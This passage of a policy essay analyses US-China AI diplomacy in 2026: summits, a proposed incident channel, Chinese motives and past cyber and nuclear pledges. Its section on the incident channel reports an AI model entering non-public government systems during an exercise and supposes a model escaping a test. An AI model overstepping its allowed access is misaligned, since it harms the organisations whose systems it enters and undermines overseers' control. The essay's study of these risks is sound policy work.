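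Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's Foreign Ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation too, but described no specific safety mechanism.

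The fullest public account of the understanding on military decisions is Bessent's television interview the following day, so it will be hard to hold Beijing to any particular wording. By contrast, both governments had included the 2024 nuclear pledge in their official summaries.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither government is known to have reported a separate session, an agenda or any result by early December.

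The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two governments will also have more urgent business than AI. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and they have yet to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that both sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

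### The incident channel

The channel agreed in September is the most practical result so far. An accident in June 2026 illustrates its purpose. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American system and might have blamed American intelligence. In a case like that, a prompt warning from Washington through the channel could keep Beijing from retaliating.

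Bessent described the channel on 10 November at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said either government could use it to alert the other directly to a serious incident involving its models. He said the wider dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He also expected an exchange of testing methods, which China's public summary did not mention.

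China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, he called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful management of differences. The American speech was therefore more detailed on AI, although Xi has been the more willing of the two presidents to talk about safety.

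Neither government has explained who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen next. Each choice involves a difficulty.

- **Staff.** Diplomats can answer at any hour but may not understand a technical report. Specialists understand it but may lack authority to speak for their government.
- **Trigger.** A low threshold would produce a stream of minor reports that each country learned to ignore. If officials waited until they were sure an incident was serious, the warning might arrive after the other side had reacted.
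- **Response.** The country under attack would want to know how the model got in, so that it could stop the intrusion. That information could also reveal the abilities of an unreleased model or a weakness that someone else could exploit.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the lack of shared criteria is itself dangerous, because a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

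The Moscow–Washington hotline did not need a list of reportable events, since a president decided when to send a message. An AI channel could start the same way. But in the Cuban missile crisis both leaders knew a crisis was under way, whereas the first person to notice an AI incident will probably be a company engineer. The company must then tell its government before the government can tell its rival, and all of this may have to happen within hours.

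A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, who declined. A government could also abuse the channel by reporting its own deliberate cyberattack as an accident. An alert would be more credible if it came before anyone had discovered the intrusion and included enough detail to help stop it.

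The channel takes no capability away from either country, so race framing gives them less reason to oppose it than to oppose a cap. Race framing could still make officials reluctant to use the channel. If Washington thought its most advanced model might decide the rivalry, it would not want to tell Beijing that the model existed, let alone that it had escaped from a test.

### What Beijing wants

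American sceptics suspect that China talks about AI safety mainly to loosen chip controls or slow the United States down. Some evidence supports this. Chinese officials complained about American restrictions at the Geneva meeting, which was supposed to be about risk. The new dialogue began inside trade consultations, where negotiators are used to trading concessions.

But Washington chose the same setting and put its Treasury secretary in charge, so any temptation to trade safety for market access exists on both sides.

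The chip market offers little evidence that China plans to use safety talks to gain access to American hardware. Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne, that there had been "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American chip that China can buy with a licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. The weak orders may suggest that Beijing is not desperate for American hardware, but it may want better chips than the H200, or the machines to make its own. Moonshot's worries about losing overseas computing power also show that Chinese companies still depend on foreign supplies.

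November was a better test. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions, and the rule on rented computing power took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked whether that agreement would affect the summit, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI but said of the summit only that the two sides were in contact, according to China News Service. Xi went ahead with the summit and asked for coordination on safety.

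Beijing therefore did not make AI safety talks conditional on chips, even though it had an obvious reason to at the time. This is limited evidence, because China gives up almost nothing by keeping a conversation open, and Xi, as the summit's host, had reasons unrelated to AI to want it to go smoothly.

The timing also indicates that Washington was not using the rule to bargain, since a government hoping to trade export controls for Chinese concessions would probably have held back new restrictions until the presidents had met. The administration may simply have been divided. The Treasury runs the talks while Commerce writes the rules, and Bessent had earlier voiced disagreement with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions.

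Chinese leaders also have grounds for suspicion. The former American officials Chow interviewed defended the talks as a source of valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could read that as intelligence gathering.

China's motives are probably mixed. A government can fear losing control of AI, want better chips and enjoy looking more responsible than its rival at the same time. The Foreign Ministry's position combines several of these aims. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that on 28 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was ready to continue the government dialogue with Washington, which he called an important pathway for spreading AI's benefits. Xinhua reported that he also wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. China has more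 allies at the UN than in a bilateral negotiation.

How much sincerity matters depends on the agreement. A warning about a runaway model is useful to the recipient even if the sender hopes for a favour in return. A promise to limit training would be much less useful from an insincere partner, but neither president has publicly offered such a promise. An American negotiator could test Beijing's sincerity by asking for something specific that China would be slightly reluctant to give, such as a report on a past incident in a Chinese laboratory.

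### Two earlier tests of restraint

Obama and Xi made a more demanding promise on 25 September 2015, eleven years before the White House announced the incident channel. They agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. They also agreed to hold regular ministerial talks and set up a hotline for cybercrime cases.

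Complying meant giving up what American officials believed were large gains for Chinese companies from stolen designs. But China also had reason to fear American penalties, because the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins by China-based groups had dropped sharply over the previous two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also cited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the publicity about Chinese hacking as factors. Some hackers may just have become harder to detect.

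The restraint did not last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping it.

The cyber pledge shows that Beijing will accept limits on a profitable activity when Washington can detect at least some breaches and threatens to punish them. It also suggests that such restraint may depend on the wider relationship. No comparable threat backs the Shenzhen understanding, and outsiders could not see a breach.

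Race framing would make a similar pledge on AI harder to write. The 2015 text depended on distinguishing commercial theft from espionage for national security, a distinction that was already unclear for aircraft engines and computer chips. If both governments regard a frontier model as the key to future power, they would treat stealing its weights as a top intelligence priority, which a ban on commercial theft would not cover.

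Talks on nuclear weapons were less successful. American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first arms-control consultation in nearly five years. The Americans proposed measures to reduce the risk of war and later complained that they received no substantive answer. On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry said it had suspended discussion of a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan.

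Taiwan may not have been the only reason. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China had about 500 nuclear warheads at the start of 2024, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile. China was expanding its arsenal quickly, and it has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Talks about the size or transparency of nuclear arsenals would have put pressure on China while it was catching up.

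The same difficulty would affect a freeze on compute. China's suspension of the nuclear talks shows that Beijing may refuse limits for reasons unrelated to how Americans talk about AI. A crisis over Taiwan could also end the AI dialogue, even if the talks were going well.

Biden and Xi made their pledge about AI and nuclear weapons four months after China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States. Beijing endorsed a principle that did not require it to disclose figures or accept inspections, while refusing to discuss its arsenal. According to EconoTimes, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, promised a dialogue on nuclear risk at the Shenzhen summit but made no new arms-control agreement.

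### Agreement during the race

Officials reached each of the AI agreements while the competition was intensifying, and Bessent's statements in 2026 show how closely the two coincided. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), and twelve days later he discussed AI with He Lifeng in New York.

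| Date | What the two governments agreed | The competition at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To hold talks on AI risk | Washington had widened its chip controls a month earlier |
| November 2024 | That humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Three days later a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI |
| May 2026 | To begin a new round of AI talks | Bessent named a Chinese lead as the "biggest risk" the following month |
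| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent that a Chinese victory would outweigh everything else |
| November 2026 | To keep humans involved in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | The rule on rented chips took effect the same day |

Race language did not prevent any of these agreements. It may even have helped Bessent defend them, since it was hard to accuse him of being soft on China. He told the New York audience that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and he promised that AI development would not slow down.

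Comparing the two presidents also counts somewhat against the view that race framing makes every kind of agreement harder. Trump's officials talked more openly about winning than Biden's did, yet they obtained a regular dialogue and an incident channel, while Biden's dialogue met once. But much else had changed by 2026. American models had broken into other organisations' systems, which made the risk of accidents more concrete. Trump wanted trade deals, enjoyed summits and planned to meet Xi four times in a year, and Bessent said American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in that span. Two presidencies are far too few to separate the effect of language from other causes.

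No public record shows the two presidents considering more ambitious proposals. Neither government is known to have formally offered the other a cap on training compute, mutual inspections of data centres, a ban on a dangerous capability or access to its best models for joint tests. There is therefore no known case of race framing ending a negotiation over such measures. If the framing does harm, it probably does so earlier, when officials decide what is worth proposing.

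Trump gave some direct evidence of this in September, when he said his reluctance to add guardrails came from wanting to preserve American leadership. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also proclaimed AI's value in global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

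But a president's stated reason may not be the decisive one. Trump also opposes regulation at home, and many of his allies in the industry would lose money from a slowdown. A president without those views would still have no reliable way to find hidden data centres, and the American testers would still have no obvious Chinese counterpart. Beijing might reject any limit that kept it behind, as it did with nuclear weapons. Any of these obstacles could have kept a cap off the agenda even if no American official had ever described AI as a race.
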